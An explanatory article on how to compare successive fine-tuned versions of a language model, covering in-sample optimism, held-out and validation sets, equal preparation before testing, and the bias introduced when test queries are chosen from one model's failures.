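# Comparing Successive Versions of a Model: Why Its Training Queries Favour the Newer One, and How Held-Out Evaluation Corrects This

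## What does it mean for a new version of a model to be better?

In pretraining, developers train a large language model on trillions of words, which teaches it to continue whatever passage it receives. Fine-tuning, the further training that follows, turns it into an assistant that answers questions, writes code or holds a conversation. Developers usually fine-tune a model several times, studying the results and gathering more material between rounds, and each round produces a new version. To decide whether the new version is better than the last, they usually give both the same queries (inputs to answer or act on, which many papers call prompts) and compare the answers.

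Whether the newer version looks better depends a good deal on which queries the developer picks. The most convenient are the ones it has just trained on, and it usually looks better on those than it will on any others.

### One round, step by step

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of a fine-tuning pipeline, the whole process of gathering queries, producing and scoring answers, and training the next version. From January 2024 to April 2025, the team at Meta built 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

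A round begins with queries, which the team drew from millions of real conversations and from chats with hired testers. It filtered out private and unsafe material, removed near-duplicates, and adjusted the mix so that at least 10% of the samples were opening turns and no single character supplied more than 3%. Models then produced several candidate answers to each query, and a judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, scored them. Meta used both trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two answers, and a preference model, which is trained on such choices to score any answer. For part of the training data, the team kept only the highest-scoring candidate for each query, and only if its score cleared a threshold.

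Meta then trained each new version on the refreshed data, starting from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly released model, rather than from the previous version. The team compared the resulting candidates with the previous version using benchmarks (public sets of test questions), side-by-side human judgements and preference-model scores. The best candidate went to an A/B test, in which a random slice of users, typically 10%, talked to the new version for a week while an equal slice kept the current one. After such a test, a developer releases or rejects the version. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 raised user engagement.

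Rounds can be much shorter. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated their models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each new assistant went straight back to the crowdworkers, whose choices between its answers were used in the next update.

Within a round, developers combine three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers in which a judge has marked the better one, and makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a preference model or a checking program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, summarises what each contributes as form from supervised fine-tuning,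 taste from preference training, and judgment from reinforcement learning against a program such as a unit test.

Developers order the training stages differently. Nie and colleagues run supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a fully open Swiss model family, puts reinforcement learning before preference training. The open recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) ends with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which it uses for open-ended quality that no program can check. The order makes little difference to how one compares versions, because any two models in such a series can be compared as old and new, including those from two successive stages of a single round.

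### Scores, win rates and Elo

When answers are either right or wrong, a version's score is the share of queries it answers correctly. Conversation has no answer key, so developers compare answers in pairs. The win rate is the share of queries on which a judge picks the new version's answer over the old version's, and 50% means the judge has no overall preference. Margins can be small: in human comparisons at Meta before the launch, versions 2 to 7 beat their immediate predecessors with win rates between 50.2% and 52.5%.

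A win rate does not measure how large each win is. A win for a slightly livelier answer counts as much as a win for a correct answer over a useless one.

With many versions in play, a table of pairwise win rates becomes unwieldy, and developers often turn to Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Each version gets one number, and a fitting procedure chooses the numbers so that the gaps between them reproduce the observed win rates as closely as possible. If the new version's rating exceeds the old one's by d points, its expected win rate is

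1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. Bai and colleagues, who use this conversion, found that crowdworkers preferred their final assistant to hired professional writers about 57% of the time, which would be a lead of roughly 50 points. Only the differences between ratings affect the win rates, so adding 1,000 to every rating would leave them unchanged.

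When answers are either right or wrong, the newer version's win rate is 50% plus half the difference in scores, provided that a query both versions solve or both fail counts as half a win for each. Queries that both solve add equally to the two scores, so only queries that one version solves and the other fails affect the difference in scores or move the win rate away from 50%. A version that solves 2 percentage points more queries than its predecessor therefore has a win rate of 51% and an Elo lead of about 7 points.

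### True gain and measured gain

Whether a new version of a model is better depends on what the model is for. In human comparisons of chat, Meta's version 7, the last before the launch, had beaten its predecessor. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, it scored 50.5%, against 68.0% for the Llama baseline that Nie and colleagues compare it with. The team was optimising for social conversation and accepted some loss elsewhere. Somebody who wanted a mathematics tutor would have said the same change made the model worse.

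So the first thing to fix is the target distribution, D: the range of queries on which one wants to know how good the model is, with each kind of query as frequent as it is in the use one has in mind. Write A(M, D) for the average score of a model M on queries drawn at random from D. The true gain is then

A(new, D) − A(old, D).

Nobody can compute this exactly, because D has no end of queries and most of them do not exist yet. What a developer can compute is the measured gain, the same difference on a finite set. Take n queries, run both versions on each, and write s(M, q) for the score of model M on query q. The measured gain is

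(1/n) × the sum over all n queries of [s(new, q) − s(old, q)].

Suppose the developer draws the n queries at random from D and used none of them to make or choose either version. Then the measured gain equals the true gain on average, and its error comes only from random sampling and tends to shrink as n grows. Without both conditions, a larger n may not help, because it can give a more precise estimate of something other than the true gain.

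An A/B test comes close to sampling from D directly, because real users supply the queries. But it is slow and exposes people to a version that may be worse. It also records what users do, which is at best a proxy for the quality of the answers. Developers therefore use offline comparisons to decide what is worth testing, but the results can differ from those of the A/B test. Meta's version 12 had a preference-model win rate of 70.7% on user traffic, far above the usual range. On internal traffic the figure was 43.7%, which would make it worse than its predecessor. The preference models had also guided the training, which further complicates the comparison. In the A/B test, the measure of how often users engaged at all rose by only 0.05%, and the amount of engagement among those who did engage fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues count the version as a failure, though a developer who saw only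 the win rate on user traffic would have expected a large improvement.

### Training, validation and test sets

Long before language models existed, statisticians routinely handled this problem by splitting the data. The model learns from the training set. The developer keeps the validation set out of training and uses it to make choices, such as when to stop training or which of several candidates to put forward. The test set is used only to score the final choice.

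People use the last two names loosely, and Carnegie Mellon's *Evaluating Statistical Models* (2011), a set of lecture notes, treats them as the same thing. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech make a more useful distinction. A set is a validation set, whatever its label, once a score on it influences which model the developer picks.

A score on the data used to build a model is an in-sample score, and a score on any other data is out-of-sample. The two can be close, but this is not guaranteed. In a classroom example from the University of Washington, a curve fitted to 32 points has a mean squared error of 174 on those points and 192 on 30 new ones, close enough for the lecturer to conclude that the curve generalises. According to the *Generalization* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, scoring a finished model on a test set simply estimates an average, because the model does not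 depend on that set. The model does depend on its training set, so the training error is in general a biased estimate. Statisticians use the term "optimism" for the amount by which the in-sample score overstates the model's performance.

Fine-tuning teams have taken over the same division, often with whole benchmarks in place of single data points. Xu and colleagues kept 37 development benchmarks, which guided their decisions and so worked as a validation set, and six held-out benchmarks, which they never consulted when selecting versions. Average scores, in per cent, rose on both between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the finished model:

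| Model | Development benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 47.3 to 55.0 (+7.7) | 48.2 to 51.7 (+3.5) |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 52.2 to 61.2 (+9.0) | 53.2 to 56.4 (+3.2) |

The development and held-out groups test different things, so the figures do not show that only the smaller held-out gains are real. The development group includes chat, tool use and safety, where the later stages of training had the most to add, and the held-out group has none of these.

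The last training stage of the 8B model shows more clearly how much depends on D. It was meant to bring the model's answers closer to a published charter of values. It raised the development average from 54.8% to 55.0% and lowered the held-out average from 52.6% to 51.7%. Two development benchmarks, one for the charter and one for chat, rose by about 10 points each, and without them the development average would have fallen too. Most of the held-out drop comes from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. GPQA scores are noisy. Lambert reports in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that repeated runs of the same model vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Whether the last stage made the model better depends mostly on how much one cares about its adherence to the charter and its performance in chat.

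Lambert, who teaches a course on post-training, says that developers use benchmark scores to decide which version to ship, and that nobody discloses which public benchmarks they held out and which they tried to improve their scores on.

### A running example

No real developer knows the true gain, so this example is invented. Suppose the old version solves 60% of queries on the target distribution and the new version solves 62%, a true gain of 2 points. This gain is modest but believable, because it corresponds to a win rate of 51%, which is within the range that Meta's annotators produced for successive versions before the launch.

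The new version trained on all 1,000 of the pipeline's training queries. The developer already has these queries and a judge to score the answers, so they run both versions on the whole set. The new version solves 150 more queries than the old one, a measured gain of 15 percentage points. This is equivalent to a win rate of 57.5%, or an Elo lead of a little over 50 points, but the true lead is about 7 Elo points.

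The new version's lead is 13 points larger on these 1,000 queries than on the target distribution. The two comparisons use the same versions and the same judge, and the arithmetic is correct, so the difference comes from the queries. Chance in picking them does not explain it. On 1,000 queries picked at random from the target distribution, the new version would solve about 20 more than the old, and chance would seldom push that number as high as 80.

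## Why do queries used in training favour the version trained on them?

Training raises a model's score on the training queries, but only some of that gain carries over to other queries. The older version has trained on those queries less, or not at all, so part of the newer version's lead on them would not appear on queries that neither version has trained on.

Statisticians have measured this effect in much simpler models. In *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, Efron (1986) took a football player's record of 100 field-goal kicks and fitted a curve with two adjustable numbers to estimate the chance of success at each distance. The curve predicted a success wherever that chance exceeded one half, and it got 31 of the 100 kicks wrong. Efron estimated that the error rate on new kicks would be about 1.2 percentage points higher. When he fitted the same kind of curve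 to 20 of the kicks, picked at random, it got 8 of them wrong, and the estimated gap rose to 6.6 points because each kick had more influence on the curve.

### Efron's formula

Suppose there are n inputs, and each has an observation y that is partly due to chance. Somebody fits a model to them, and the model gives a fitted value f for each input. The in-sample error is the average of (y − f)². Now imagine collecting a fresh observation y′ for each of the same inputs and scoring the same fitted values against those. The error will usually be larger, and the expected difference is

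expected optimism = (2/n) × the sum over all n inputs of Cov(y, f).

Cov(y, f) is the covariance between an observation and its own fitted value. It is positive if the fitted value tends to be high when the observation happens to be high. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, call these covariances self-influence terms.

To prove this, we expand both squares and subtract. The terms in f² cancel, and so do the averages of y² and y′², which leaves the average of 2yf − 2y′f. The fresh observation y′ was not used in the fitting, so the average of y′f is the average of y′ times the average of f. The average of yf is that same product plus the covariance of y and f. The difference is therefore twice the covariance for each input.

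Fitting makes the covariance positive because it pulls each fitted value towards its own observation, including the noise, which will be different in fresh observations. A model that ignores the data has zero covariance and no optimism. A model that memorises every observation has f = y, so its in-sample error is zero and its expected error on fresh observations is 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. Least-squares regression with p coefficients fitted to n observations falls in between, with an expected optimism of 2σ²p/n.

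Efron showed that the covariance formula also holds when one counts right and wrong predictions, which is closer to how developers score models. In a simulation with 20 data points per trial, the in-sample error rate averaged 25.4%, while the true error rate averaged 34.2%. The in-sample rate was too low in 80% of the trials.

Language models have billions of parameters, so the ratio p/n is no guide for them. A more useful quantity is self-influence, which is how much training on a query changes the model's answer to that same query. All the usual fine-tuning methods have some self-influence, because each adjusts the model's answers to the training queries themselves.

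The other change concerns the inputs. Efron's formula compares old and fresh observations at the same inputs, but a mathematics problem has one right answer, so a fresh observation of it would be identical. The formula would give an optimism of zero even for a model that had memorised the answer key. A developer wants to know the score on new queries. Rosset and Tibshirani account for new inputs by adding two terms to the formula, one for the extra bias they bring and one for the extra variance. They prove that neither term is negative in least-squares regression. In ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients, the variance term can be negative if the shrinking is heavy. No theorem guarantees that every model will score better on its training queries than on new ones.

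Self-influence shows up directly in a small language model. In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with lookup tables that store separate information for each short run of tokens (the word-pieces that a model reads). They trained it on the same text several times, but after the first pass they stopped training its predictions following a random 2% of three-token sequences. During the second pass, the gap between the error on new text and the error on training text grew by 0.007 for the excluded sequences, compared with 1.018 when they were not excluded. For another random 2%, which the model kept training on, the gap grew by about 1.0 whether or not the first group was excluded. So nearly all the growth for a given sequence came from training on that sequence. The result is unusually clear because the tables let the model fit each sequence more or less separately. In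 a model without them, training on the other sequences also affected the excluded ones.

### Two versions, two amounts of optimism

A developer is comparing two versions, and both may have some optimism. Write T for the newer version's training queries and, as before, A(M, T) for the average score of model M on them. The optimism of M on these queries is

O(M) = A(M, T) − A(M, D),

where D is the target distribution. Rearranging gives A(M, T) = A(M, D) + O(M). Subtract the old version's score from the new one's, and the result is

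measured gain = true gain + O(new) − O(old).

This reading assumes that, apart from their use in training, the queries in T are a fair sample of D. The way the pipeline collects them can make that assumption false.

In the invented example, the new version solves 75% of the 1,000 training queries, 13 points more than on the target distribution. The old version never saw those queries and solves 60% of them, the same as on the target distribution, so its optimism is zero and the whole bias comes from the new version.

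Now suppose the old version trained on half of the pool and solves 65% of the 1,000 queries. Its optimism is 5 points. The measured gain falls from 15 points to 10, and the bias is 13 − 5 = 8 points.

| What the old version trained on | Old version's score | New version's score | Measured gain | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of the pool | 60% | 75% | 15 | 13 − 0 = 13 |
| Half of the pool | 65% | 75% | 10 | 13 − 5 = 8 |
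| All of it, with equal optimism | 73% | 75% | 2 | 13 − 13 = 0 |

Dropping the 500 queries that the old version trained on makes the overestimate larger. If the old version solves 60% of the 500 it didn't train on and the new version solves 75% of them, the measured gain is back to 15 points. Keeping only the 500 queries that both versions trained on reduces the overestimate but doesn't remove it. The old version must solve 70% of those to reach 65% overall, so the measured gain there is 5 points, still more than twice the true gain.

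The bias cancels only if the two versions have equal optimism, and training both on the same queries doesn't guarantee that. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with reinforcement learning, making 20 passes through the same set of problems. If the model after pass 5 is the old version and the model after pass 20 is the new one, both have trained on every problem in the set. Success on those problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06% between the two versions, while accuracy on MATH-500, a separate set of 500 problems, stayed at around 72%.

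(The training score at pass 5 is lower than the score on MATH-500. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the change in each score is more informative than the gap between them.)

On two harder benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found that the average accuracy of a single attempt rose from 37.3% to 37.7% over the same 15 passes, while the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A developer who cared about the second figure would have good reason to keep the older version, even though results on the training problems would have strongly favoured the newer one.

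The bias can also favour the old version. If a developer retrains each version from the same starting model on refreshed data, as Meta did, the new version's training set may lack some of the queries used to train the old one. The old version then has an advantage on those queries because only it was trained on them.

### Answers, formats and skill

Suppose the training queries are word problems, and the checking program accepts an answer only if the model puts it in a box at the end. A new version can improve on these queries because it has memorised that the answer to a certain problem is 42, because it has learned to use the box, or because it has become better at turning a story into an equation.

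Memorised answers help only on the training queries and close copies of them, so they add to optimism and contribute almost nothing to the true gain. If test queries leak into the training data, memorised answers raise the test score too, which is why developers check for contamination. Better equation-writing, which is what the developer hoped for, also helps on new problems. Using the box helps on every query that requires one, so it raises the score on same-source held-out queries, which the developer sets aside from the same supply, as much as on the training queries. Whether it belongs in the true gain depends on D, because the improvement helps real users only if they also need boxed answers.

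A model can memorise and improve at the same time, and the two are hard to separate in practice. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes an extreme case, a model trained on a single problem. After 1,860 steps, its answer to that problem mixed correct working with meaningless text. Yet it solved 74% of MATH-500, and the example answer that the paper prints from that benchmark reads normally. Remembering one answer can't account for that score. Some of the improvement from this kind of training comes from fixing the format of answers, though some training problems produced gains beyond that. The topic of the training problem didn't reliably predict what improved. For example, training on one number theory problem led to a lower number theory score than training on a precalculus problem. Someone who compared versions only by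 reading their answers to the training problem might have concluded that the model was getting worse.

In supervised fine-tuning, too, a model can memorise its training examples and still improve on new problems. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training runs with the same number of updates, on examples that spell out long chains of reasoning. Many passes over a small set gave substantially better benchmark results than fewer passes over a larger one. The paper leaves open why memorising the examples should help. For a developer comparing versions, the result means that a large optimism is no evidence that the true gain is small, because both can grow in the same run.

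Even a real skill learned in training improves performance on only some tasks. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The models improved on unseen mathematics, from school exercises to competition problems. They improved only slightly on code and science questions, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. For a general assistant, much of the gain on new mathematics problems would not carry over to its other tasks.

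### When the bias is small

Efron's kicker suggests that optimism is small when there are many data points and little freedom to fit each one. For language models, this roughly means a large, varied pool of queries and few passes over it.

Yu and colleagues trained a model with a lookup table for three passes over texts ranging from 6 million to 994 million tokens. The gap between training and validation error shrank more than tenfold as the text grew. They then took the model trained on about the largest amount of text, where the gap was 0.21, and gave it five passes over small sets. The gap rose to 0.92 on code, 0.68 on mathematics and 2.46 on more text of the original kind. These large gaps depend on the lookup table, and a similar model without one had a far smaller gap after 20 passes. But the direction of the change matters for fine-tuning, because developers usually pretrain on enormous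 corpora with little repetition and then fine-tune with several passes over small sets.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce much optimism. In *GrammarRL* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model learned to produce output that follows a formal grammar, and its scores on training and test examples stayed close throughout.

Tan and colleagues tested repetition more systematically by holding the total amount of training fixed and varying how often each problem came up. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm to performance on held-out problems, while using each one 100 times led to clear overfitting. Even at 25 passes or fewer, the training score may still overstate the true gain, so the result doesn't justify comparing versions on training problems. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, for example, 15 further passes added 8 points to the training score but left the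 held-out score unchanged.

To find out whether the bias is small in a particular case, a developer therefore has to score the versions on held-out queries too, and might as well use those scores to compare them.

### Causal evidence from 56 models

The best causal evidence concerns practice at a type of question. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models, which have only been pretrained. It divided them into models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers started to report adding instructions, questions and answers to their pretraining data. Among models pretrained with the same amount of compute, the newer ones scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

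The newer models may have scored higher because they were better or because they had trained more on similar questions. Most developers had not published their data, so nobody could check. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, with three passes over each set. The newer models' lead disappeared, leaving a difference of about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had gained far more from this training than the newer ones, which is consistent with the newer ones having already had some similar training.

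They also ran the experiment in the other direction, using only older models. They left one group unchanged and fine-tuned a copy of the same models for one pass over the practice material. The fine-tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. After both groups were fine-tuned further on the same material, the difference dropped to 0.6 points on each benchmark. In a preprint under the same title, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) had split the older models at random into a treated and an untreated group, and saw the same pattern. Practice alone can therefore create a lead of this size, which almost disappears when both groups get the same practice.

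The newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions. ARC and HellaSwag are two other benchmarks whose questions come with four possible answers. The usual scoring method doesn't show the model a list of options, but checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, the newer models had no lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with the options listed, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Rewriting MMLU in the opposite direction removed nearly all of the lead there. If the newer models had memorised the answers, one would expect them to lead in both formats.

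These models came from many different developers, and the practice material taught the task without revealing the test questions. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about memorised answers. They are relevant to the part of a version's advantage that comes from knowing the type of question. Held-out queries from the same source don't remove that part.

Explaining the actual newer models this way also requires assuming that fine-tuning at the end has about the same effect as mixing similar material into pretraining, and that the fine-tuning went on long enough for earlier exposure to such material to no longer make a difference. The first assumption has some support. A classifier given only a model's GSM8K score and training compute could tell newer models from older ones 73.9% of the time. After the older models had received some of this fine-tuning, its accuracy was 52.5%,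 hardly better than guessing.

The second assumption fails on some benchmarks. On MMLU Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, equal practice cut the newer models' lead only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. One likely reason is that MMLU Pro questions have ten options and most of the practice questions had four. With six wrong options removed from each question, practice cut the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the remaining lead was not statistically significant. Practice apparently has to match the test quite closely, including in the number of options.

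The results are similar for models that have already been fine-tuned. Among 36 chat and instruction-following models, the newer ones led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K, but the gaps shrank to 0.1 and 2.7 after all the models had equal practice.

### Giving both versions the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes in general took it up. They recommend a similar approach for language models, giving every model equal preparation before testing.

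Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on a larger scale, with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training set, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and scored each one on the matching test set. They then measured how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a τ of only 0.55 before the models were fine-tuned, compared with 0.84 afterwards.

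This is good evidence that unequal preparation had been distorting the rankings, but weaker evidence that the new ranking is the one a developer needs. Zhang and colleagues say they measure a model's potential, meaning how well it can do after adaptation, and they recommend direct testing to judge whether a model is ready to deploy.

For two versions of one model, the procedure would be to fine-tune both on the same queries, for long enough that any earlier head start no longer matters, and compare them on queries that neither has seen. Held-out queries are still necessary because scores on the fine-tuning queries would again be too optimistic, and might not be equally so for both versions.

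Preparing both versions equally before the test can hide real improvements, because users get each version as the developer releases it. Suppose the new version's true gain of 2 points came entirely from learning to lay out its answers in the way users ask for. Equal preparation would teach the old version the same layout, and the measured gain would fall towards zero, although users would have noticed an improvement. The problem is worse for alignment. If a round of training taught the new version to refuse dangerous requests, teaching the old version to do the same before the test would hide the change the developer wants to check.

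Equal preparation also requires access to both models' weights, or at least a provider that allows fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers don't make fine-tuning easy, and that many newer benchmarks come without training data. A developer comparing its own versions has the weights and the data, so its main obstacle is computing time. In the study of 56 models, fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, and running the tests took about 400.

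The method is more useful when the developer is choosing which version to train further, because the old version may be as good a starting point as the new one.

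## Can the way queries are collected tilt the comparison even if neither version trained on them?

Yes, and the tilt can favour either version. Splitting the measured gain into true gain and optimism relied on the queries being a fair sample of the target distribution D, apart from their use in training. Removing every query that either version trained on eliminates the optimism, but the remaining queries may still suit one version better, perhaps because people wrote them with one model in mind or kept them because one model had failed.

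### Queries written for the model in use

People learn which prompts work with a model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had only been pretrained, so it continued whatever text it received. Someone who wanted a summary often did better to write the start of a document that would lead into a summary than to ask for one. OpenAI then made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human demonstrations and preferences. InstructGPT responds to plain requests, so a test made of them suits it.

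In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 on queries from customers whose data they had kept out of training. These customers had been using early versions of InstructGPT. Hired labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answer to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues warned that queries designed for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, and they repeated the evaluation on queries that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger model sizes.

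GPT-3's performance did depend on wording. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before a query so that GPT-3 would follow instructions. With the better of their texts added, InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71%, which cuts its Elo lead from about 300 points to about 155. But InstructGPT evidently also did well on queries written for GPT-3, so changing the source of the queries made little difference.

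Any such bias may be small. With a win rate of 85% and a margin of error of 3 points, a small bias would have been hard to detect and would not have mattered. But Meta's annotators preferred successive versions by only 0.2 to 2.5 points over an even split, so a bias of 2 points could decide the comparison there.

Developers usually collect queries while people are using the older version, which tends to favour that version. In a long conversation, the older version wrote the earlier replies, and the new version has to continue from them. Users also stop asking for things that the current model does badly. Ouyang and colleagues had to pay labellers to write their first instruction-style queries because customers seldom sent such queries to GPT-3. If they had tested only on GPT-3's ordinary traffic, few queries would have tested whether a new model had learned to follow instructions.

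### Queries kept because the old version failed them

Developers collect queries that the current version gets wrong so that they know what to work on and can check whether the next version fixes those problems. But the difference between the two versions' scores on these queries doesn't measure the overall improvement.

Suppose two versions are equally good. Each solves a query with probability 0.9 on half of all queries and 0.3 on the other half, so each scores 60% overall. Whether a query is easy for one version is independent of whether it is easy for the other. The developer runs the old version once on 1,000 queries and keeps the ones it fails.

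The old version fails about 50 of the 500 queries that are easy for it and about 350 of the 500 that are hard. The developer keeps these 400 queries. When the old version tries them again, it solves about 45 of the 50 easy ones and 105 of the 350 hard ones, or 37.5% of the 400. For the new version, the 400 queries are an ordinary mixture of easy and hard, so it solves 60% of them. The measured gain is therefore 22.5 points, even though the true gain is zero.

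The old version's score rises from 0% to 37.5% on the retest because some of its failures were bad luck. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The score stays below 60% because the kept queries include a larger share than usual of queries that are hard for the old version. If the developer counts the recorded failures instead of retesting, the old version scores 0% and the apparent gain is 60 points.

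Collecting failures of the new version reverses all of this:

| Queries used | Old version | New version | Measured gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Old version's failures, both versions retested | 37.5% | 60% | +22.5 |
| Old version's failures, as recorded | 0% | 60% | +60 |
| New version's failures, both versions retested | 60% | 37.5% | −22.5 |
| New version's failures, as recorded | 60% | 0% | −60 |

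The cases in the last two rows can easily happen in practice. Before a release, testers attack the new version and write down what goes wrong. If the developer then runs the old version on the same attacks to see whether the problems are new, the new version will tend to look less safe even when the two are equally safe.

A short formula covers every retest in the table. Write K for the model whose failures the developer keeps, and p(M, q) for the chance that model M solves query q in one attempt. K fails a query with probability 1 − p(K, q), so that is the weight the query has in the kept set. Taking the weighted average of p(M, q) gives

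M's expected score on the kept queries = A(M, D) − Cov(p_K, p_M) / (1 − A(K, D)),

where the covariance, taken over queries drawn from D, is large when the queries that are easy for K are also easy for M. If M is K itself, the covariance is the variance of K's own success probabilities. In the example that is 0.09, and 0.09/0.4 is the 22.5 points that the old version loses. Subtracting the old version's score from the new one's gives

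measured gain = true gain + [Cov(p_K, p_old) − Cov(p_K, p_new)] / (1 − A(K, D)).

The version whose hard queries more closely match K's loses more. When K is the old version, this is normally the old version itself, but the new version may lose nearly as much because successive versions of one model tend to find the same things difficult. If the two versions in the example agreed, for 90% of queries, on whether the query is easy, the new version would score 42% on the old version's failures and the bias would be 4.5 points. If they agreed on every query, the bias would disappear, provided the developer retested both.

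A retest helps only if the model's answers vary between attempts. If the developer has set the old version to give the same answer every time, it will fail every kept query again.

Developers can shorten a test without this bias by dropping only the queries that both versions solve, since those add nothing to the difference. Suppose that on 1,000 queries drawn at random from D, the old version solves 600 and the new one 620, the true gain of 2 points from the running example, and that both solve 500 of them. Then only the old version solves 100, only the new version solves 120, and neither solves 280. A developer who keeps only the old version's 400 failures sees the new version solve 120 of them, an apparent gain of 30 points, and misses the 100 queries on which it got worse. If the developer instead keeps all 500 queries that at least one version failed, the new version leads by 20, and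 dividing by the original 1,000 gives the correct gain of 2 points. The developer has to run both versions on the full set first and record its size.

### Eighteen models as the filter

In the formula, K can be a third model, and test-makers have often used one. As models began to get nearly everything right on older benchmarks, researchers made the tests harder by removing questions that an existing model answered easily, or by asking people to write questions that it got wrong. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined how much the result depends on the choice of that model, which they call the adversary, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*.

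They used four datasets, two for judging whether one sentence follows from another and two multiple-choice tests of common sense. For each of 18 adversaries, they first fine-tuned the adversary on a small part of the training data and used it to turn every example into a list of numbers. They then trained many simple classifiers on those numbers, each on a random subset of the training examples. They removed a test question as easy if enough of the classifiers got it right, and repeated the process until few easy questions remained. Finally, they fine-tuned the same 18 models separately on the full training data and scored every model on every filtered test.

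Stronger adversaries produced tests that were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%. Random guessing would score about 33%.

The order of the models also changed with the adversary. Stronger models still tended to rank higher on the two common-sense datasets, but strong adversaries scrambled the ranking on the two sentence datasets. Phang and colleagues point out that some of this is to be expected. All the models scored within a range of about 10 points just above chance, so a few questions can move a model several places. Bias therefore explains only part of the instability in the rankings, and noise may explain more of it.

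Models that shared a base with the adversary dropped in rank in a way that noise cannot explain. When Phang and colleagues filtered a test with a given pretrained model and then scored the version of that model fine-tuned on the full data, the fine-tuned version fell several places in the ranking in nearly every case. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom, and no model rose.

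The fine-tuned model that fell in the rankings was trained separately from the model that did the filtering, and on more data, but it still inherited the weaknesses of their common base. Two versions that a developer trains from one base should therefore both score lower on a test made up of that base's failures, and much of the bias should cancel. If the developer switches to a new base between versions, only the old version is at a disadvantage, and the switch will look better than it was.

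People who write difficult questions by hand can produce the same effect. For the ANLI dataset, crowdworkers wrote questions in rounds and saw at once whether the model they were trying to fool, the adversary, had got each one right. In the second and third rounds the adversary was RoBERTa-Large. Phang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large afresh on other data and tested it on those rounds. Most models scored at chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. They are cautious about this result because few such datasets exist and only two of their models had served as adversaries in them.

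Selecting by failure also changes what the test contains. Five people labelled each question in the sentence datasets, and they agreed less on the questions that survived filtering by stronger adversaries. Some of these questions may be hard, some ambiguous, and some mislabelled. A comparison on them therefore partly measures which version happens to agree with the majority of annotators.

Phang and colleagues suggest using several adversaries together, so that the whole penalty doesn't fall on one model. *ArenaBencher* (2025) takes a similar approach with more recent models, rewriting test questions with feedback from three models instead of one. The rewritten questions were harder for all the models in the pool. A version that resembles the pool more closely than the other version does is therefore still at a disadvantage, although the penalty is spread across more models.

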